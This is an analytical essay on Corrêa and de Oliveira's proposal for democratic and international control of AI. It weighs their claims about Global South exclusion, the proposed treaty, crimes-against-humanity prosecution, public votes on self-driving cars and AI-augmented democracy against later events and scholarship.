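Corrêa and de Oliveira also accuse foreign companies of using poorer countries as a testing ground. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that used personal data to target voters. They say it tried out its tools in elections in Nigeria (2015) and Kenya (2017), where data protection was weaker, before working on the campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump and on Brexit.

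Kenya's election in August 2017 can't have been a trial run for Britain's referendum in June 2016 or Trump's election that November, because it came after both. The paper's mistake may come from Mohamed, Png and Isaac, who make the same claim in their article on decolonial AI. Nigeria's election did come first, but one campaign is weak evidence of a general practice of testing on the poor.

The paper's point about what happened afterwards is stronger, and it doesn't depend on which election came first. The lawsuits that led to the company's closure in 2018 followed revelations about its work in the United States and Britain, while its work in Nigeria and Kenya had provoked nothing comparable. But this complaint is hard to reconcile with the paper's low opinion of online privacy, because if the company chose Nigeria and Kenya for their weak data protection, voters there needed stronger privacy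 law.

### Who writes the rules

Corrêa and de Oliveira use these cases to make an argument about exclusion. They start from a view common in the philosophy of science, that values from outside science, and not only the search for truth, influence what scientists and engineers build and how others use it. Ethics guidelines likewise carry the values of the societies that produce them, and their writers don't aim to protect other countries or marginal groups. People at the margins are the first to feel the side effects of rapid change, but they have had almost no say in the guidelines, since hardly any come from the Global South.

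The argument is weakest where it infers whom a rule protects from whose values the rule reflects. A rule from abroad can still help. Brazil's data protection law resembles the European one, and a Brazilian whose face ends up in a leaked database has reason to be glad of it. Corrêa and de Oliveira have an answer in an article by Mary Carman and Benjamin Rosman, who asked whether a principle of explainable AI suits research in Africa, given the continent's history of foreign rule and imposed values. But that is a reason to examine an imported rule before adopting it, and the rule may still prove suitable.

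The paper's main example of resistance is the refusal of India, Indonesia and South Africa to sign the Osaka Track. Japan launched the track at the G20 summit in June 2019 to promote international rules on e-commerce and data flows, to be negotiated at the World Trade Organization. Corrêa and de Oliveira explain that the text did not represent the three countries' interests and denied them the freedom to industrialise digitally in their own way. For example, a government that has to let data leave the country freely can't require foreign companies to store it locally, which some governments see as a way to build a domestic industry.

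This shows that taking part in negotiations doesn't guarantee influence over the text. It is a weaker example of exclusion, because the three governments were present and could refuse, an option a delivery rider in Jakarta doesn't have. The Global South was also divided, since Brazil signed.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac's theory connects the Osaka Track with the other cases. They distinguish algorithmic oppression, in which automated decisions keep one group subordinate to another, from exploitation, which covers badly paid data work and the testing of products on vulnerable populations. They call it dispossession when a few countries or companies make the rules for everyone else. As an example of the dependence that can result, Muldoon and Wu give an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses.

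The theory explains data labelling well but only partly explains police cameras in Brazil. Foreign companies may sell the equipment, but Brazilian authorities decided to use it. Brasil de Fato reported that the governor of Bahia, from the left-wing Workers' Party, told an audience in China in 2019 that he was very happy with the first results. The same year, a minister in a right-wing government encouraged wider use of the equipment. More Brazilian delegates at international conferences would not have helped Davi, because he lacked influence over his own state's government. This exclusion within countries most directly supports the paper's demand for public control.

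### Equality and the idea of progress

De Oliveira took up inequality within Brazil three years later, in *A decolonial critical theory of artificial intelligence* (2024). He points out that Brazil has been among both the world's ten largest economies and its ten most unequal countries. More than 52 million people, a quarter of the population, live in poverty or extreme poverty, and over 72% of them are black or brown. He argues that the country can't become fully democratic without what he calls intersectional egalitarianism, a commitment to reducing economic, gender, racial and environmental inequalities together because the same people often suffer from several of them.

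The word "decolonial" marks a difference from "postcolonial". De Oliveira follows the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano in holding that the hierarchies of race, labour and knowledge created by colonial rule persisted after countries such as Brazil became independent. This gives him a reason to distrust European ideas of progress. The philosopher Amy Allen had argued that leading critical theorists justify their standards by treating modern Europe as the outcome of a historical learning process, which casts other societies as latecomers. De Oliveira accepts this criticism but thinks that Axel Honneth's theory of recognition and Rainer Forst's theory of justification can be reworked so that they don't rely on the story of Western progress.

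For AI, this means that a country shouldn't assume it is advancing because it adopts what richer countries use. De Oliveira still sees AI as a way to promote equality through digital inclusion, by which he means that AI and digital government should help more people take part in democracy. This is a more hopeful view of what AI could do for the poor than that of the 2021 paper, which discusses prosecutions and prison sentences for company owners.

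The call for inclusion does not specify what people should be included in. Many poor Brazilians have been included in police databases without asking to be, which is different from being able to take part in public decisions online. De Oliveira also quotes with approval Walter Mignolo's view that decolonial thought should offer only a conversation between different local histories, not universal answers, but the 2021 paper had relied on universal human rights and an international court to enforce them.

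## The proposal for public control and how it was received

Corrêa and de Oliveira end their paper with an agenda for giving the public that control. Many countries, including the leading AI powers, would sign a treaty under which an international body could prosecute their companies for crimes against humanity. The treaty would also require AI technologies to be "validated by public opinion before they are deployed". Corrêa and de Oliveira leave its details open because they think an international democratic process should settle them.

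### The treaty

Each society would set its own goals for AI by majority, while international bodies protected human rights and democratic sovereignty. AI companies would cooperate instead of racing. Software would be open source by default, meaning that anyone may inspect, change and reuse it.

No such treaty exists. The closest thing to a forum for negotiating one is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, though other accounts give different figures. According to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the Dialogue exists to exchange practices, share experience and build common approaches. It has no power to implement anything, but Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*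 (2026) reports that participants called for a shift from abstract ethics to implementation. Corrêa and de Oliveira had made much the same call five years earlier.

The delegations were divided over human rights, which the treaty was supposed to protect everywhere. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their positions on human rights law. The scholars thought the states were most likely to make commitments on access to the technology. The countries Corrêa and de Oliveira want to speak for may therefore care more about getting AI than about having a court police it.

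A treaty would also need the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The United States took part in the Dialogue only at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. China is building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed its founding agreement. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, they ruled out AI regulation, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The UN has so far scheduled only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

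Open source fits awkwardly with the rest of the agenda. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall the copies, so a country that votes against the model can't easily keep it out. There is still a good case for openness in poorer countries. Xinhua quotes Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel, as arguing that open-source AI lets the Global South adapt the technology to local needs (Wang and Chen, 2026). Song also heads an AI institute in Shanghai, and Chinese companies make the best downloadable models, so China has an interest in this argument.

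Brazil has made more progress with an ordinary law. On 10 December 2024, the Senate passed an AI bill, PL 2338/2023, that sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people and their rights (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The systems it would ban outright include those that select and attack targets without human intervention and those that predict crimes, according to Vilela in the newspaper *BSB Capital*. But the Senate's text exempts AI made only for national defence, so it is much narrower than the paper's proposal to treat any use of autonomous weapons against people as a crime against humanity.

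The bill then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, where a committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a digital rights organisation. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he could reach an agreement with the Senate, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, after the national elections, according to Caldero (2026) in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*. A treaty would probably take even longer, because 163 delegations would have to agree on the text instead of one legislature.

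### Prosecution for crimes against humanity

Corrêa and de Oliveira want international law to treat four things as crimes against humanity: making work precarious on a massive scale, automating the oppression of any population, using autonomous weapons against people, and using technology to exploit people. They suggest that a company that commits one of these crimes might have to close and its owners might go to prison for up to 30 years.

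They name two courts that might hear such cases, but neither could do so under its present rules. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries only individuals, so it could imprison an owner but couldn't prosecute or close the company. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, allows life imprisonment in the gravest cases and otherwise limits prison terms to 30 years, which is probably where the paper's number comes from. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, so it can't try a company or its owner.

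Company owners have been imprisoned for such crimes before. In 1948 an American military tribunal in Nuremberg sentenced the industrialist Alfried Krupp to 12 years, partly for using slave labour. But the Rome Statute defines crimes against humanity as certain acts, such as murder, enslavement or persecution, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The accused must also know about the attack. Forced labour could meet this definition, and so perhaps could a government's use of AI to persecute a minority. Paying workers a few cents per label or replacing drivers with software almost certainly wouldn't.

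The member states could change the Statute, but a new crime would bind only the members that accepted it, and letting the court try companies would need ratification by seven eighths of the members. France proposed this during the 1998 negotiations over the Statute, but the delegates couldn't agree on it. The United States and China have never joined the court. Brazil has, so in principle the court can already try a foreign executive for a crime committed there. The United States might well resist, since in 2025 it imposed sanctions on ICC judges and prosecutors over cases involving American and Israeli nationals.

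Corrêa and de Oliveira also want to add a right to "Protection against Technological Exploitation and Violence" to the "UN Charter of Human Rights", but no document has that name. If they mean the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the new right would itself be soft law.

Two less drastic options would give the treaty some force. It could let one member sue another at the International Court of Justice for failing to control its companies, as some existing treaties do. Countries could also use their own criminal law. Brazil's penal code already sets a prison term of two to eight years for employers who keep workers in conditions similar to slavery, including degrading conditions. Neither option would apply to a company in a country that did not join the treaty, but the paper's proposal has the same limitation.

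### Who votes on self-driving cars?

Public validation is the most original of the three demands. Corrêa and de Oliveira want companies to prove that their technology serves local goals before people have to live with the consequences. Medicines already need approval before sale, but that approval comes from experts who examine trial results, while under this proposal the public would decide.

Corrêa and de Oliveira's main example is self-driving vehicles in Brazil. Uber reported more than a million drivers in the country, and independent drivers owned 703,000 of its 1.94 million trucks. A union counted 1.85 million motorcycle couriers in 2017. (The paper puts these couriers at 30% of the Brazilian workforce, but the workforce was around 100 million people, so they were closer to 2%.) Corrêa and de Oliveira say the public should critically examine the technology because so many livelihoods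 are at stake.

In a national vote, however, those workers would be a small minority. A million Uber drivers and the owners of 703,000 trucks make up a little over 1% of Brazil's more than 150 million voters, and adding the couriers brings the share to about 2%. Their families and many sympathisers might vote with them. But passengers far outnumber drivers, and if driverless rides were cheaper, many passengers would have a reason to approve them. Traffic victims have an interest too, since more than 30,000 people die on Brazilian roads each year and rejecting a vehicle that was safer could lead to avoidable deaths.

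If only drivers, the people most affected, could vote, they would probably reject self-driving cars, and passengers could fairly object that one occupation had a veto over everybody's transport. A city-by-city vote would fit the paper's preference for local decisions, but a truck from São Paulo to Recife crosses several states, and cities along the route could vote differently.

The result would also depend on the question put to voters. "Should Brazil allow self-driving cars?" combines safety, prices and jobs in a single choice. Voters might answer differently if companies first had to pay into a fund for displaced drivers. Whoever writes the question has much of the power over the result, and Corrêa and de Oliveira don't say who that should be. They also don't say whether a spam filter needs a vote, or whether a company needs a new vote after every software update.

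If passengers outvote drivers, the cars are validated, but the drivers' loss of secure work might count as precarious labour on a massive scale, which the same agenda treats as a crime against humanity. A company could therefore be prosecuted for doing what the public had approved. Corrêa and de Oliveira could reasonably reply that human rights limit what a majority may decide, as they do in most constitutions, but judges would then make the final decision in the cases where drivers most need protection.

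Corrêa and de Oliveira see part of this danger, admitting that popular validation could produce discriminatory policies because "sometimes the masses opt for the unthinkable and inhumane". Oddly, they attribute this lesson to Francis Galton and the wisdom of crowds. In 1907, Galton reported that the middle guess of nearly 800 people at a livestock fair came within 1% of the weight of an ox, which is evidence in favour of crowds' judgment. The paper also leaves open how far international bodies should be able to sanction the industry. Without an answer, the agenda has no settled protection for a minority that loses a vote.

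Public control could also take forms other than a referendum, such as the citizens' assemblies and public hearings that *Democratising AI* mentions. An assembly of randomly chosen citizens could hear from drivers, passengers and engineers, and then recommend conditions such as a compensation fund, which a yes-or-no vote can't do. The 12 hearings on Brazil's bill were a weaker form of control, because speakers could advise the deputies but not bind them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a scale for comparing such forms, based on how much power over a decision passes to a democratic process.

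### Augmented democracy

Corrêa and de Oliveira accept that people could hardly study every AI product before it went on sale. They argue that the main obstacle to direct democracy is now people's limited capacity to think about hundreds of decisions, rather than communication. They propose augmented democracy, which uses AI to help citizens take part in many more decisions than they could handle unaided. The physicist César Hidalgo popularized the idea in a 2018 talk, in which he imagined software agents that learn a person's views and vote as that person would.

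Corrêa and de Oliveira cite two public websites as evidence that people's limited mental capacity is an obstacle. On Decide Madrid, which the city council launched in 2015, residents could propose policies, and a proposal went to a city-wide vote if 1% of residents aged 16 or over supported it. Users made more than 20,000 proposals in the first few years, and only two reached the threshold. This is consistent with people being unable to read them all, though many proposals may simply have been unpopular. Senador Virtual, run by the Chilean Senate, lets people vote on bills, but the result doesn't bind the senators, so low interest in it is weak evidence about people's mental capacity.

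Brazil has a similar site, the Senate's e-Cidadania portal, where an idea for a law needs 20,000 supporters before senators examine it. In 2026, 19 ideas had reached that number by about the start of October, according to Senado Notícias.

In 2021 there was little evidence that augmented democracy could work. Corrêa and de Oliveira mention Sam, a chatbot presented as a virtual politician in New Zealand, and federated learning, a method for training a model on many people's devices without collecting their raw data in one place. Sam never held office. Federated learning can protect voters' privacy, but it doesn't provide a way to combine their wishes.

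Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo (2024) later ran a proper test in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, visitors to a website compared pairs of policy proposals, drawn from a set of 67 based on the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained language models on some of these choices and used them to predict others left out of the training data.

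In the first version of the study, the models predicted 69% to 76% of individual choices correctly, where guessing would get about half right. They also did better than a rule that assumes everybody prefers the proposals of the candidate closest to their own politics, so they had learned something about people that party loyalty doesn't capture. The researchers then estimated the preferences of all the participants from a sample. Adding the models' predictions improved the estimate when the sample contained less than about 30% to 40% of the participants.

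Accuracy of 75% is useful for an opinion survey, but an agent voting with that accuracy would go against its owner's wishes in about one decision out of four. The models also predicted the choices of liberal and college-educated participants better than those of others. A system with this flaw would represent poor Brazilians worst, the people Corrêa and de Oliveira most want to include. Current models might well predict more accurately, since those in the experiment are now far behind the best. But the participants were visitors to a political website, and better models alone can't correct for the absence of people who never visited it.

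Better prediction would still leave two problems. Most people have no opinion on a new technology until they have heard the arguments, so an agent would have to invent one for them. The handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the deliberative view that good decisions come partly from public debate, not only from adding up preferences. AI that summarises the arguments for citizens would fit this view better than AI that votes for them. The second problem is that the AI industry would probably supply the models that represent voters, so its governance may be the worst candidate for such experiments, though Corrêa and de Oliveira call it perhaps "the perfect candidate".

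### Reception and the wider debate

Corrêa and de Oliveira cited the paper in their 2023 survey, *Worldwide AI ethics*, among critics of ethical principles without law. This shows they still held the view, but it isn't evidence that the paper influenced other people. Three other works discuss the same idea and each raises a difficulty for it, though none is a reply to the paper.

In *Democratising AI*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues suggest that democratic governance takes priority over the other kinds of democratisation. On their view, wider access to AI, or wider participation in building it, is acceptable only if the people affected want it. This counts against the treaty's rule on open source, since a public with real control might decide that some models are too dangerous to publish. The best reply is that people can't govern AI systems without independent information about them, and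 if only the company can inspect a system, the public has to rely on the company's description. That supports giving independent inspectors access, but it doesn't require publishing every model.

Johannes Himmelreich argues against the whole approach in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He says that calls for more participation often duplicate existing institutions, that participation takes time and money and so creates injustices of its own, and that it is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would prefer to make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic. The objection about time and money is serious for the paper, since a courier who works 12 hours a day has less time for public consultations than a company lobbyist.

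The charge of duplication is less convincing for facial recognition in Brazil, where there was no law on police use and so little for public participation to duplicate. It is weaker still at the international level, where there is no elected legislature. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses the view that global decisions about AI are legitimate only if they are open to democratic influence, while noting that the procedures will probably differ from those within a state. Himmelreich's alternative could still be better for Brazil. A regulator with a clear mandate, open records and a duty to hear drivers might protect them more reliably than a referendum they would lose.

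Marie-Therese Png, one of the three researchers behind decolonial AI, describes a "paradox of participation" in *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022). Institutions can include people from the Global South while continuing to harm them, and their presence may even make the result look legitimate. The consultations before the UN Dialogue illustrate the risk. More than 600 people registered for one of them, with three minutes for each speaker, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Participation Challenge Facing the UN Global Dialogue on AI*. Hearing everyone would have taken 30 hours. At a session in May 2026, many who had registered to speak never appeared on the list of speakers, and the organisers had published no criteria for choosing speakers. One of the Dialogue's co-chairs later acknowledged criticism that the Dialogue couldn't accommodate all member states, according to the Global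 Network Initiative, a digital rights alliance.

The paradox is a reason to change how participation works, not necessarily to give it up. In *From Participation to Agenda-Setting*, Data Privacy Brasil asks organisers to consult people while the agenda is still open, and to record dissent, along with which contributions they accepted or rejected and why. Brazil has some experience with this because it hosted NetMundial, a 2014 internet governance conference that the organisation recommends as a model. The same rules would improve public validation, because drivers who could help write the question would have some influence even in a vote they were likely to lose.
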